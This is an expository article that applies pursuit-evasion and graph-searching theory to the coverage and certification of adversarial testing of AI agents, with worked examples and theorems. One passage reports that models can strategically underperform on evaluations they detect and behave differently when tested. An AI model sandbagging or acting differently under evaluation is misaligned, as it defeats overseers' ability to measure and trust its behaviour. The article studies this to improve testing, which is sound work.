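# What pursuit-evasion theory says about the coverage of adversarial search for AI agent failures

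## How looking for an agent's failures resembles hunting an evader

Pursuit-evasion theory is a branch of mathematics about searchers trying to catch an evader who is trying to stay free. It is used to work out on which maps the searchers are certain to succeed, how many of them that takes and how long they need. Standard examples are cops chasing a robber through city streets, a rescue party searching a cave and a ship hunting a submarine. Testing an AI agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them over many steps) is also a search. An agent can work well in nearly every situation and fail badly in a handful that nobody has tried. The tester looks for that handful and, if nothing turns up, has to decide whether the agent has no such failures or the search missed them.

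Much of this work is called red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system on purpose to expose its weak points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment and adds that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for red-teaming by the public, the practice aims mainly for coverage, a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do, but lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Pursuit-evasion theory can at least define *coverage* precisely, as the part of the space of possible failures that a finished search has ruled out. Few researchers have applied the theorems directly to AI agents, though, and most of what the theorems imply for testing rests on analogy.

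### A robot and ten thousand rooms

Suppose a company wants to test a delivery robot that carries parcels across a room. The room contains one table, which can stand in any of 100 places in the left half, and one chair, which can stand in any of 100 places in the right half, giving a grid of 100 × 100 = 10,000 layouts. An *environment setting* is a layout together with the robot's starting point and whatever else the tester fixes before the robot sets off. A *run* is one attempt at the crossing. An *oracle* decides whether the run counts as a failure. Here the oracle is a collision sensor; for a chatbot it might be a human judge or a second model. The *failure region* is the set of settings in which the robot fails, always or with some probability. In the simplest case, the region is a single layout, such as the one with the table in place 37 and the chair in place 82.

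Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) formalised the same set-up in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The tester picks an initial condition x and observes an outcome C = c(x, Z), which is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Z is the randomness in the agent and its surroundings, which the tester can neither see nor control. In their driving simulator, x is the shape of a race track, and in their other task, it is a simulated humanoid's initial standing pose. The chance of failure averaged over the initial conditions of normal use is p = E[c(X, Z)]. The chance of failure from one particular initial condition is f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1). Search theorists would call this a *detection probability*, the chance that one look in the right place finds the evader.

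A setting can also include events that happen during the run. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, let an adversary disturb the environment at every time step, so a setting becomes a sequence of disturbances. If a passer-by can push the chair in one of four directions or leave it alone at each of 20 steps, the 10,000 layouts become 10,000 × 5^20 settings, about 10^18. The adversary chooses disturbances to make the system break a safety rule. Testing that picks settings to make the agent fail, whether or not they represent normal use, is called *adversarial search*. Often the tester has only *black-box access* and sees just the system's inputs and outputs. With *white-box access* the tester also sees the internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but such proofs are hard for large systems.

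### The random-testing baseline

Any cleverer method has to beat the plainest one, which is to draw settings at random from normal use and count failures. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to η, the tester needs

n = ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/η) / p

runs, where the approximation is good for small p. For the robot p is 1 in 10,000. With η = 5% the numerator is ln 20, very nearly 3, and n comes to about 30,000. After 10,000 random runs, one per layout on average, the chance of having missed the bad layout is still 37%, because random draws repeat some layouts and skip others.

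Current guidance on testing AI uses the same arithmetic. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean runs as enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, if the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to black-box agents that learned by trial and reward, and gives about 45 clean episodes for a rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

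For rare catastrophes the bill grows quickly. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for whom one crash outweighs the good of 100 million faultless miles. The maker needs at least 100 million test miles for reasonable confidence, and by the formula about 300 million for a 5% chance of a miss. Their median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. A random tester would need some 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took. (Their appendix also puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p runs above 50%. That looks like a slip: the limit they give there makes it e^−2, about 13.5%.)

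A *null result*, a test campaign that found no failures, therefore puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and with random runs that bound never reaches zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a null result shifts the odds between two possible rates. If a model produces no harm on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the odds that its rate of harm is one in 1,000 prompts rather than one in 2,000 are multiplied by only 0.77. Kaur also points out that p depends on the judge as well as the model, since a stricter judge flags more borderline answers and so raises p even when the model stays the same.

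The same analysis applies to adversarial search. Let q1 be the chance that a search campaign elicits a failure from a dangerous agent, and q0 the chance that it elicits one from an acceptable agent. If n independent campaigns all find no failures, the odds that the agent is dangerous are multiplied by ((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))^n. At q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, one campaign that finds no failures divides the odds by nine; Kaur estimates that the passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. These rates are illustrative, and a tester who has never seen the agent's failures has no direct way to measure q1.

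### Where the theory came from

The strongest results in pursuit-evasion theory concern searches for which q1 equals 1, meaning that the plan finds an evader if there is one. One of the field's origins is the work of Rufus Isaacs, who joined the RAND Corporation in 1948. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) recounts that he sketched the basic ideas in an internal paper of November 1951, *Games of Pursuit*. The players in a differential game move continuously, under equations that can limit how fast they go and how sharply they turn. Isaacs defined these games mathematically in a 1954 RAND memorandum, *Differential Games II*, and presented the theory to readers outside RAND in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. Its last chapter introduced search games, in which the searcher has to find a target without seeing where it is.

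A separate line of research began in 1967, when Breisch asked in a cavers' journal how small a rescue party can be and still be certain of finding a person lost in a cave (quoted in Nisse, 2018, *Network Decontamination*). Torrence Parsons formulated the problem mathematically in 1976 by replacing the cave with a graph, a set of junctions and the passages between them. Nikolai Petrov later arrived at much the same problem independently in the Soviet Union. In this tradition, the searchers must guarantee capture without any probabilistic assumption (Fomin and Thilikos, 2008, *An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching*).

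That requirement separates it from the search theory that Bernard Koopman published in 1956 and 1957 for naval warfare. Koopman started from a probability map of where the target might be and asked how best to allocate limited search effort across it. Chung, Hollinger and Isler describe his exponential law for random search in *Search and Pursuit-Evasion in Mobile Robotics*. The random-testing baseline has nearly the same form, since (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

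### From a plan that cannot miss to a proof of absence

In the definition that Nisse takes from Parsons, a search plan for k searchers is a set of k routes such that, whatever route the evader takes, at least one searcher is in the same place as the evader at some moment. The plan doesn't depend on any guess about where the evader is or how it behaves. If the searchers follow such a plan to the end and meet nobody, there was no evader, because a searcher would have met it whatever route it took.

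If a search plan is sure to find any evader that exists, then completing it without finding one proves that none exists. Any proof that pursuit-evasion theory can offer a tester rests on this inference. The plan's property is called *guaranteed capture*, and the completed search is a *certificate of absence*. The plan must have a time by which it would have caught every possible evader, because if it only guaranteed capture "eventually", the searchers could never conclude that there was no evader. *Rapid Recovery from Robot Failures in Multi-Robot Visibility-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2021), which is about teams of robots that search a building, includes such a finishing time in its problem statement. The paper also notes that a plan sure to detect one evader is sure to detect each of many, since the same reasoning applies to each separately. One such plan can therefore find all of an agent's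 failures, however many there are.

The plan for the delivery robot is to try every layout once. If the robot always behaves the same way in a given layout and does not change between runs, 10,000 runs without a collision prove that none of the 10,000 layouts causes one. Random testing took three times as many runs and still left a 5% chance of missing a failure. In Kaur's formula, trying every layout once gives q1 = 1 and, if the sensor raises no false alarms, q0 = 0, so one campaign without a collision reduces the odds that a failure exists to zero.

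### Four questions for the tester

A theorem about searchers and evaders applies to an agent only if its assumptions hold for that agent. Chung and colleagues classify search problems by whether the target moves, whether it acts against the searcher, whether the sensors are perfect, and what kind of space is being searched. The corresponding questions for a tester are whether the failure moves, whether it reacts to the searcher, whether one look always detects it, and whether the tester knows the full map of settings.

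A failure stays at the same setting throughout the search if the agent is frozen, resettable and deterministic. An agent is frozen if nobody alters its program or learned parameters during the search, resettable if each run starts from the same state with no memory of earlier runs, and deterministic if the same setting always leads to the same behaviour. Such an agent is equivalent to a fixed table with one entry, pass or fail, for each setting. Testers cannot assume that these conditions hold. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for red-teaming AI agents, lists flexible state resets and deterministic transitions among the requirements for reproducible red-teaming, and finds that several earlier platforms often lack them.

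Retraining can move an agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from successive points in its training, running each version 160,000 times. Reliability went up and down, and picking the final version would not have given a robust agent. The study measured how often each version fell but did not map which poses caused the falls. Apart from sampling noise, though, the rate can change only if the failure region changes or the chance of failure inside it changes.

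Memory between runs can have the same effect within a single test campaign. Suppose the robot stores a sketch of the last room it crossed and uses it as a first guess about the next one. The robot passed in layout 200 early in the sweep, but it would fail there after a run in layout 5,000. In graph-searching terms, the searcher had *cleared* layout 200, but it is now *contaminated* again, meaning that the evader could be there. The sweep can therefore finish without finding a failure that was present the whole time. Enough searchers can still guarantee the capture of a moving evader (the smallest sufficient number is the map's *search number*), but only because the evader has to travel along passages that they can block. When retraining changes an agent, it is hard to say what would count as a passage.

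An evader that reacts to its pursuer is harder to catch than one that moves at random. Chung and colleagues give the example of a room with a round obstacle in the middle, where pursuer and evader can see each other and run equally fast. An evader who responds to the pursuer can stay on the far side of the obstacle forever, while one who wanders at random will eventually walk into the pursuer, even if the pursuer stands still. A flaw in the robot's vision does not respond to the search, but an agent that can tell a test from real use can. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. The runs are then no longer independent. If every answer depends on the agent's single judgement that it is being tested, thousands of clean runs may carry hardly more information than that one judgement does.

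A tester who is unsure how the failure behaves can assume the worst. A plan that catches an evader who has unlimited speed and knows where every searcher is will also catch a slower, less informed one. Underestimating the evader invalidates the proof that the plan works, whereas overestimating it only adds effort. That extra effort can be large, and Chung and colleagues warn that plans against so powerful an adversary may be too conservative for practical use.

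Guaranteed capture also requires that searching the right place always finds the evader. Suppose the robot's wheels slip at random, and in the bad layout it hits the chair only half the time. One sweep then misses the failure with probability 1/2, and five sweeps, 50,000 runs in all, miss it with probability 1/32. Further sweeps lower this probability but never bring it to zero. The oracle can also miss failures. If the sensor never registers a light touch, every sweep will miss it, so repetition does not help. Removing the randomness to avoid missed failures can change the agent under test. The driving agent of Uesato and colleagues failed roughly half as often when it always took its most likely action as when it drew its actions at random, so finding no failures in the first version would not show that the second has none.

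A sweep also depends on a complete map, which in testing is the list of possible settings. Even a perfect sweep proves nothing about settings missing from that list. If some rooms also have a glass door, the 10,000 layouts don't cover the whole space. Some spaces can't be fully listed. A race track in the driving simulator depends on twelve continuous numbers, so there are infinitely many tracks, and the tester has to infer from the tracks tried what would happen on the ones in between. Corso and colleagues note that, in general, complete coverage with black-box access may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples, and a search that finds no failures only adds to confidence. Machines with a bounded number of internal states are an exception, because theorists have treated testing them as a formal game in which the bound takes the place of the map.

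## Searching a cave for an evader who keeps moving

In the cave that Breisch described in 1967, the lost person wanders, so they may enter a chamber a minute after the rescuers have checked it. *Pursuit-evasion in a graph* (Parsons, 1978) assumes the worst case, in which the searchers cannot see the evader, who can run at any speed and always happens to choose the best route.

A certificate of absence requires a finishing time. Alspach, in *Searching and Sweeping Graphs*, cites a lemma of Parsons that every search plan that guarantees capture on a finite graph has one.

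Continuous routes are awkward to reason about, so most of the theory uses a discrete game that graph theorists call edge search. According to Fomin and Thilikos, Golovach proved it equivalent to Parsons's problem. Every passage starts out contaminated. In one move the searchers can place a searcher on a junction, remove one, or slide one along a passage to the next junction. A slide clears the passage if another searcher stays at the starting junction or every other passage there is already clear, because then the evader can't slip in behind. If an unguarded route joins a contaminated passage to a clear one, the clear one becomes contaminated at once, because the evader has no speed limit. The searchers win when all the passages are clear at the same moment.

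### Paths, rings and stars

One searcher can clear a path, which is a line of passages with no branches. The searcher moves from one end to the other, and the evader cannot get past.

One searcher cannot clear a ring, because wherever the searcher slides, the evader can come round from the other side into the passage just cleared. Two searchers can clear it by starting together at one junction. One stays there while the other slides all the way round and returns.

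A star with three legs also needs two searchers. One searcher can clear leg 1 by sliding from its tip to the centre, but moving into leg 2 leaves the centre unguarded, and an evader in leg 3 can then run into leg 1. With two searchers, one stays at the centre while the other slides in from the tip of leg 1, lifts off, and repeats this for legs 2 and 3. One searcher can clear a map only if it is a path.

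### Trees and grids

The star is the smallest case of a rule that Parsons found for trees, which are maps without rings. Suppose three branches meet at a junction and each branch, on its own, needs N searchers. The whole tree then needs N + 1. This is enough because one searcher can hold the junction while the other N clear the branches in turn. With only N, at some point during the clearing of the second branch all the searchers are deep inside it, leaving the junction unguarded, and the evader can run from the third branch into the first. Parsons also proved the converse, that a tree needs N + 1 searchers only if it has such a junction.

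The rule shows how slowly the number grows. A single passage needs one searcher. To force a second, a tree must contain three branches of at least one passage each. To force a third, it must contain three branches that each need two searchers, which makes at least nine passages. Each further searcher triples the size, so a tree that needs k searchers has at least 3^(k−1) passages. Turned round, a tree with m passages needs at most

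1 + log₃ m

searchers. Nine are enough for any tree with 10,000 junctions, and some trees of that size need all nine.

The logarithm arises only because the evader is fast and invisible. Alspach compares this with a game in which the two sides take turns, move one passage at a time and can see each other. One searcher wins that game on every tree by walking towards the evader.

Grids need far more searchers. One plan clears a square grid with n junctions on each side using n + 1 searchers. It puts a searcher on every junction of the left-hand column, and the extra searcher clears the passages within that column. The n searchers then move across to the next column one after another, the extra searcher clears that column, and they repeat this until they reach the right-hand edge.

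No plan can clear an n-by-n grid with fewer than n searchers. At some point a whole row or column of passages becomes clear for the first time. If it is a row, every column crosses that clear row but still contains a contaminated passage. Each column therefore has a junction where clear passages meet contaminated ones, and a searcher must stand there. That requires n searchers, one for each column, and the same argument applies if a column clears first. A grid of 10,000 junctions thus needs 100 or 101 searchers, while a tree of the same size needs at most nine.

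The searchers have to guard the frontier, the set of junctions where cleared territory borders contaminated territory. A well-planned frontier stays tiny on a tree, but on a square grid it grows with the side of the square. In a cube with n junctions along each side, cleared layer by layer, the frontier is a whole layer, or n² of the n³ junctions. On any map with m junctions, m searchers are enough, and all m are needed if every junction connects directly to every other and m is at least four.

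### Why giving up ground never saves a searcher

None of these plans ever loses a passage once it is clear. Plans of this kind are called monotone. It is not obvious that the best plan should be monotone, since a small team might gain by abandoning one area, using the freed searchers elsewhere and coming back later. Megiddo and colleagues conjectured that this never helps, and LaPaugh (1993), in *Recontamination does not help to search a graph*, proved it. If k searchers can clear a map at all, k searchers can clear it without any recontamination. (The argument for trees above tacitly relied on this when it took the branches one at a time.)

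Bienstock and Seymour (1991), in *Monotonicity in Graph Searching*, found a much shorter proof. They describe a plan only by the sets of clear passages X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on after each step. The list starts with the empty set and ends with the whole map. Each step adds at most one passage but may lose any number. Write δ(X) for the frontier of X. The sizes of frontiers obey the inequality

|δ(X ∩ Y)| + |δ(X ∪ Y)| ≤ |δ(X)| + |δ(Y)|.

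Among all lists whose frontiers never exceed k, choose one that minimizes the sum of |δ(Xᵢ)| + 1 over all steps, breaking ties by the fewest clear passages summed over all steps. Suppose this list loses ground at step j, so that some passage belongs to Xⱼ₋₁ but not to Xⱼ. If the union of the two sets has a smaller frontier than Xⱼ, then replacing Xⱼ with the union gives a list with a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice. Otherwise, by the inequality, the frontier of their intersection is no larger than that of Xⱼ₋₁. Replacing Xⱼ₋₁ with the intersection then gives a list with no larger a sum and fewer clear passages, which also contradicts the choice. So the chosen list never loses ground, and the rest of the proof converts it into moves for k searchers.

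The theorem guarantees a plan short enough to serve as a certificate. A monotone plan clears each passage once, so the number of moves is proportional to the size of the map, and a sceptic can go through them one by one and confirm that no junction on the frontier is ever left open. Without the theorem, the only plans for the smallest team might have been too long to check. Nisse knows of no other way to show that a short certificate always exists.

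The theorem is about the number of searchers under these rules, and it fails under some similar rules. The game lets a searcher jump from one junction to any other, which cavers can't do. Alspach reports that if searchers must walk, some maps have no monotone plan for the smallest team that could clear them. The same is true if the cleared area must stay in one piece. Nisse cites a map with about 400,000 junctions that 281 searchers can clear under that condition, while every monotone plan needs at least 290. Recontamination can also be necessary when the searchers look along lines of sight.

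Whether monotone plans are good enough also depends on what the searchers are trying to minimize. *Maximum vertex occupation time and inert fugitive* (2008) considers an evader that moves only when a searcher is about to land on it, and minimizes the longest time that searchers occupy any junction. Requiring a monotone plan can make that time longer by an arbitrarily large margin. *On minimum cost edge searching* (2013) instead minimizes the number of searchers in use, summed over all the clearing steps. A monotone plan can always achieve the lowest total, but on some maps no single plan achieves both the lowest total and the smallest team. A tester with a fixed number of machines might therefore want a different plan from one who pays for machines by the hour.

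### How hard it is to find the smallest team

Finding a plan that uses the fewest searchers is hard, even though a computer can check a plan quickly. Megiddo and colleagues proved that deciding whether k searchers can clear a map is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It remains NP-complete on flat maps where no more than three passages meet at a junction. For trees, an algorithm can compute the search number in time proportional to the size of the tree. For a fixed team size, such as five searchers, deciding whether the team can clear a map also takes time proportional to the map's size, but the constant of proportionality rises very steeply with the size of the team.

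A tester can prove that no evader is present with any plan that guarantees capture, even if it uses more searchers than necessary. Not knowing the map matters more. Nisse describes searchers who discover junctions only as they reach them and who must keep the cleared area connected. A team with one more searcher than the smallest monotone team can still clear any map by trying sequences of moves in order, but this takes exponential time and gives up cleared ground along the way. If the searchers may never give up ground, on some trees with n junctions they need about n/log n times as many searchers as a team with a map.

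Mathematicians know so much about this game partly because its search number turned up independently in the study of graph structure. The link is clearest in *node search*, a variant by Kirousis and Papadimitriou in which searchers do not slide and a passage becomes clear once both its ends are occupied. The node search number differs from the edge search number by at most one. The sets of junctions that searchers occupy at each stage of a monotone plan form a list with three properties: every junction appears somewhere, the two ends of every passage appear together at least once, and each junction appears in one unbroken stretch of the list, because searchers never have to return to it. Graph theorists call such a list a *path decomposition*, and its width is the size of the largest set minus one. The smallest possible width is the map's *pathwidth*, and the node search number equals the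 pathwidth plus one.

Pathwidth measures how far a map is from being a single thick line, and branching increases it. *Excluding an Apex-Forest or a Fan as Quickly as Possible* (2026) restates the classic result that pathwidth has a fixed upper limit across a family of maps if and only if there is some forest (one or more separate trees) that none of the maps contains, even after deleting passages and merging neighbouring junctions. When there is such a limit, one team size is enough for every map in the family, however large.

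### When the searchers can see the evader

Suppose the searchers can always see the evader and adjust their moves. The lecture notes *Tree-Decompositions of Graphs* put the searchers in helicopters. The evader sees a helicopter approaching and, before it lands, can run anywhere along unguarded passages, so the searchers have to cut off every way out before they land on the evader.

Two searchers can catch a visible evader on any tree. One lands on a junction, and both look to see which branch the evader is in. The other lands on the next junction in that branch, then the first lifts off and moves ahead of it, and they repeat this until the evader has nowhere left to go. They never go back to check the branches they passed, because they know the evader isn't there. If the evader is invisible, searchers have to check every branch, so the sets of junctions they occupy have to be arranged in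 a line. If those sets may form a tree instead, the corresponding width is the *treewidth*, and the smallest team that can catch a visible evader is the treewidth plus one. The same number suffices for an invisible evader that sits still until a searcher is about to land on it.

Fomin and Thilikos print this number as the treewidth minus one, which must be a misprint for plus one. A single passage between two junctions has treewidth 1, so the printed formula would give zero searchers. Catching a visible evader there takes two, because the evader can escape a single searcher by running to the other end each time the helicopter comes down. Seymour and Thomas's theorem in *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width* also gives plus one, because it shows that an evader can escape as many searchers as the treewidth but no more.

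How much seeing the evader helps depends on the map. On trees, it reduces the number of searchers needed to two, from a number that grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. On the n-by-n grid, which has treewidth n, node search requires n + 1 searchers whether or not they can see the evader.

### Proofs that a team is too small

A plan that always catches the evader with k searchers proves that k are enough. Proving that k are too few is harder because it means ruling out every plan. The standard way is to give an escape strategy for the evader.

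A *haven* is such a strategy. For every set of junctions that the team could occupy, it specifies one connected piece of the remaining map where the evader should be. *Directed Tree-Width* adds the condition that when the searchers occupy additional junctions, the new piece must lie inside the old one, so the evader can always get from one safe piece to the next. On a 3-by-3 grid with three searchers, the evader can stay in the largest piece left. Four searchers can catch the evader. Three of them take the middle row, which leaves a line of three junctions above and another below. The fourth lands in the middle of the line that contains the evader, driving it into a corner, and a searcher who is not next to that corner flies over and lands on it.

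A *bramble* gives the same kind of proof without listing every position of the team. It is a collection of connected regions, any two of which overlap or have a passage between them. If k searchers can never stand in all the regions at once, some region is always free, and the evader can always reach it. On the n-by-n grid, removing the bottom row and the right-hand column leaves a smaller grid, in which any row and any column together form a cross. Any two crosses overlap. The bramble consists of all these crosses, the bottom row, and the right-hand column without its lowest junction. With fewer than n − 1 searchers in the smaller grid, some row and some column are both empty, so occupying every cross takes n − 1 searchers. The bottom row and the right-hand column take one more each. So n searchers always leave a region free, and the grid needs n + 1. Seymour and Thomas proved that a suitable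 bramble exists whenever a team is too small to catch a visible evader.

An evader can avoid capture in more cases when the searchers cannot see it, and the proof has to track the cleared territory instead of the evader's position. Bienstock, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas introduced *blockages* for this purpose. Roughly, a blockage divides the regions with small frontiers into those the team could have cleared and those it could not, so that no single move leads from one kind to the other.

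### What a searcher would be in testing

An agent that doesn't change during the test campaign corresponds to a map with no passages, so there is no frontier between cleared and uncleared areas to guard. Pursuit-evasion theory is useful here only if the agent changes during the campaign.

Suppose engineers keep adjusting the delivery robot's software while the tester works through the 10,000 layouts, and each adjustment can shift a collision by at most one place of the table or one place of the chair. If the tester numbers the places for each in a row, the layouts form a 100-by-100 grid. A searcher standing on a junction is then a regression test, an old test that the tester repeats after every change to check that it still passes. After each adjustment, the tester reruns one column of about 100 layouts and tries one new layout. The tester stops rerunning a layout once all its neighbours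 are either clear or being rerun. If the whole sweep finds no collision, none remains, but the sweep takes about a million runs, compared with 10,000 for a robot that nobody adjusts.

That conclusion depends heavily on the one-place limit, because a regression test only reveals a failure that is in the held layout when the test runs. If one adjustment could shift a collision by two places, the collision could jump over the held column between rounds of tests. The theorems can allow the evader unlimited speed because a searcher at a junction blocks it, and even an infinitely fast evader can't get past. A tester who can't block failures this way has to show that they move slowly.

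The tester also needs to know where the passages are, meaning which settings a failure can move between. For ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes list the functions a change could affect. There is no such list for retraining a neural network, and if a change can move a failure from any setting to any other, every junction on the map connects to every other. The search number then equals the number of settings, and the tester has to repeat all 10,000 layouts after every adjustment. The search is not much easier when a setting is a combination of many yes-or-no options and a failure can move by flipping one of them. For such maps, Nisse gives the number of searchers as proportional to n/√(log n) for n combinations, if the cleared area must stay in one piece. The share of the map that the tester must hold at once therefore shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the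 number of options.

In other respects the cave model is too pessimistic. An evader recontaminates an unguarded area instantly, while a failure that engineers have removed may take several updates to return. Nisse describes a version of the game in which a junction stays clear for a fixed number of steps after the searcher leaves. If it stays clear for two steps, one searcher can clear any ring by going round it twice. Restricting the evader's direction helps even more. Alspach considers maps whose passages are one-way for the evader but not for the searchers. If the evader can never return to a junction it has left, one searcher is enough, even on a map where every junction connects to every other. Similarly, if adjustments to the robot could only push a collision to the right, a single sweep from left to right would find it without any regression tests.

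## Searching a building by sight, on planned and on random routes

A guard in a building can clear a whole room by looking through the door, whereas searchers in a cave have to run into the evader. Guibas, Latombe and colleagues analysed search by sight in *Visibility-Based Pursuit-Evasion in a Polygonal Environment*, with patrolling security robots as one intended use. The building is a floor plan with n straight walls, and the searchers and the evader are points moving inside it. A searcher sees every point it can reach by a straight line that crosses no wall. The evader can move at any speed, and the searchers don't know where it starts. A plan wins if some searcher eventually sees the evader, whatever continuous path the evader takes.

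### Keeping track of what is clear

At any moment the searchers know their own positions and the contaminated set, which is the set of points where the evader could still be. Guibas and colleagues call the two together the *information state*. The search is over when the contaminated set is empty, so *Problem Formulation* (LaValle, 2020) describes the task as verifying that there is no evader.

A computer can keep track of the information state even though a floor plan has infinitely many points. The parts of the building that a lone searcher can't see form separate pockets, each behind a corner or a door frame. An evader with no speed limit could be anywhere in a contaminated pocket, so each pocket needs only one label, clear or contaminated. Suppose the searcher walks towards a corridor whose far end is a contaminated pocket, hidden round a corner. If the searcher turns back before seeing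 the whole end, the pocket has changed shape but is still contaminated. Once the searcher sees the whole end, the pocket disappears, and it reappears with the label "clear" when the searcher steps back. When two pockets merge, the result is contaminated if either of them was.

Labels change only when pockets appear, disappear, merge or split. Guibas and colleagues therefore divided the floor plan into cells within which the searcher's exact route doesn't affect the labels, and used a program to search for a sequence of cells that ends with every label clear. A building without holes has at most about n³ cells. The number of labellings can grow exponentially with the number of pockets (ten allow 1,024), but the program solved most of the buildings they tried in a few seconds on a 1990s workstation.

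### How many searchers a floor plan needs

In a building without holes, such as pillars or courtyards, the number of searchers needed grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the number of walls. A straight line between two suitable corners splits any such floor plan into two parts, each with at least a third of the walls. One searcher stands on the line so that the evader can't cross it unseen, while the rest of the team clears one part and then the other. The whole building therefore needs at most one more searcher than the part that needs the most. Each part can be split in the same way until only triangles remain, and one searcher can see all of a triangle. Since each cut leaves at most about two thirds of the walls on either side, a building with 1,000 walls needs fewer than 20 searchers.

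Some buildings need a team of that order. Guibas and colleagues take one of Parsons's trees and draw each passage as a corridor with enough bends that nobody can see from one end to the other. Sight then gives the searchers no advantage, so clearing the building takes as many searchers as clearing the cave.

Holes make the search harder, and even one pillar can be enough to make a lone searcher fail, as in Chung and colleagues' room with a round obstacle. With h holes, on the order of √h + log n searchers are always enough and sometimes necessary. The lower bound comes from a grid of streets in which the blocks are the holes. A grid with k streets each way has about k² blocks and needs on the order of k searchers. For the upper bound, about √h searchers form a barrier that leaves at most two thirds of the holes on either side, and the team then divides each side in the same way. The number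 of searchers in a barrier shrinks by a factor of √(2/3) at each level, so all the barriers together need only about five and a half times as many searchers as the largest.

Bent corridors can reproduce any flat map, so finding the smallest team is NP-hard here too. LaPaugh's theorem that searchers never need to give up cleared ground does not hold for search by sight. Guibas and colleagues drew a building that one searcher can clear, with k pairs of dead ends in a row and a recess above them. Clearing each new pair exposes the recess again, so the searcher has to clear it k − 1 times, and k grows in proportion to the number of walls. Guibas and colleagues left open whether some buildings need far more repetition, so even the shortest winning plan might be too long to check.

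### A building in which every fixed route fails

Suppose three corridors lead off a hall, and each bends twice before its dead end. A searcher who can see the dead end of corridor 1 can't see the hall or anything in the other two corridors. If the searcher will go to corridor 2 next, the evader moves to the end of corridor 3 while the hall is out of sight. When the searcher is at the end of corridor 2 and will go to corridor 3 next, the evader moves to corridor 1. An evader who knows the route can do this forever, whatever the order of the visits. LaValle gives a general condition under which one searcher cannot clear a building. The building has three hiding places, and nothing visible from a position with a view of one is also visible from a position with a view of another.

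Suppose the searcher now chooses at random. After reaching the end of corridor 1, it returns to the hall and picks corridor 2 or corridor 3 with equal probability. The evader is in one of them, since it couldn't get into corridor 1 without meeting the searcher, and it can't change corridors while the searcher is watching the hall. The searcher therefore finds it with probability 1/2. If the searcher picks the wrong corridor, the evader can move as it likes, but it faces the same odds in the next round. Its chance of going ten rounds without being found is 1 in 1,024.

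Isler, Kannan and Khanna proved that a single searcher choosing its route at random can find an evader in any building without holes. *Hybrid Control for Visibility-Based Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Isler, Belta and colleagues, 2004) sets out the strategy. The searcher divides a floor plan with n corners into n − 2 triangles by drawing lines between corners. Without holes, the triangles are connected like a tree, so a searcher standing in one of them blocks every route between the branches that meet there. At each triangle, the searcher chooses a branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of dead ends in it. A round ends when the searcher reaches a dead end.

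Suppose there are L dead ends ahead of the searcher, and the evader is in a branch that contains l₁ of them. The searcher chooses that branch with probability l₁/L. At the next junction the evader is in a smaller branch with l₂ dead ends, which the searcher chooses with probability l₂/l₁, and so on. If the searcher has to go all the way to a dead end to find the evader, the probability that every choice is right is

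(l₁/L) × (l₂/l₁) × … × (1/lₘ) = 1/L,

because everything between the ends cancels. If the evader is nearer, the probability is higher. A building with n walls has fewer than n dead ends, so each round succeeds with probability at least 1/n.

With the weights, a searcher in a long corridor with 20 rooms off it reaches each room once in 20 rounds on average. If it tossed a fair coin at each door instead, it would reach the last room only about once in half a million rounds.

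The bound of 1/n holds in every round, whatever happened before, so the chance that the evader survives k rounds is at most

(1 − 1/n)^k ≤ e^(−k/n).

With 100 walls, 300 rounds bring the chance of missing an evader below 5%. The formula is the one for random testing with p = 1/n, but in random testing p was an average over normal use, while here 1/n holds even against the best possible evader. One searcher who moves at random can thus replace a team of order log n, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. A search of 300 rounds has up to a 5% chance of missing an evader who is there, so meeting nobody does not prove that the building is empty.

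The evader may know the strategy in full, see the searcher at all times and move at any speed, as long as it doesn't know how the coins will fall. If the searcher tosses all the coins in advance and the evader learns the results, the searcher is walking a fixed route, and in the building with three corridors it will never find the evader.

The proof also requires a building without holes, because a lone searcher can fail when there is a pillar, even if it moves at random. *Geometric Pursuit Evasion* (Klein, 2014) cites a random strategy for buildings with h holes that needs a team of order √h and succeeds with probability at least 1/n² per attempt. Randomness therefore removes the log n term from the team size but not the √h term.

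### When neither side can see

In the games so far, the evader could watch the searcher. Isaacs's 1965 book posed a game in which neither can see the other. A monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room whose shape they both know, and catches her by coming within a small distance. Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s, showing that both players do best by moving at random. The princess runs to a random spot, waits there for a moderate time, then runs to another. The monster divides the room into narrow strips and repeatedly picks one at random to search, regardless of which strips it has already searched.

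If a room is a single straight passage, the monster can simply start at a random end and sweep to the other. The princess can wait in the middle and, just before the monster could arrive, run to a random end. Half the time she runs into the monster halfway through the sweep, and half the time she lasts until its end, so catching her takes on average three quarters of the time needed to cross the passage. A more complicated mixture of routes cuts that average by about 8.6%.

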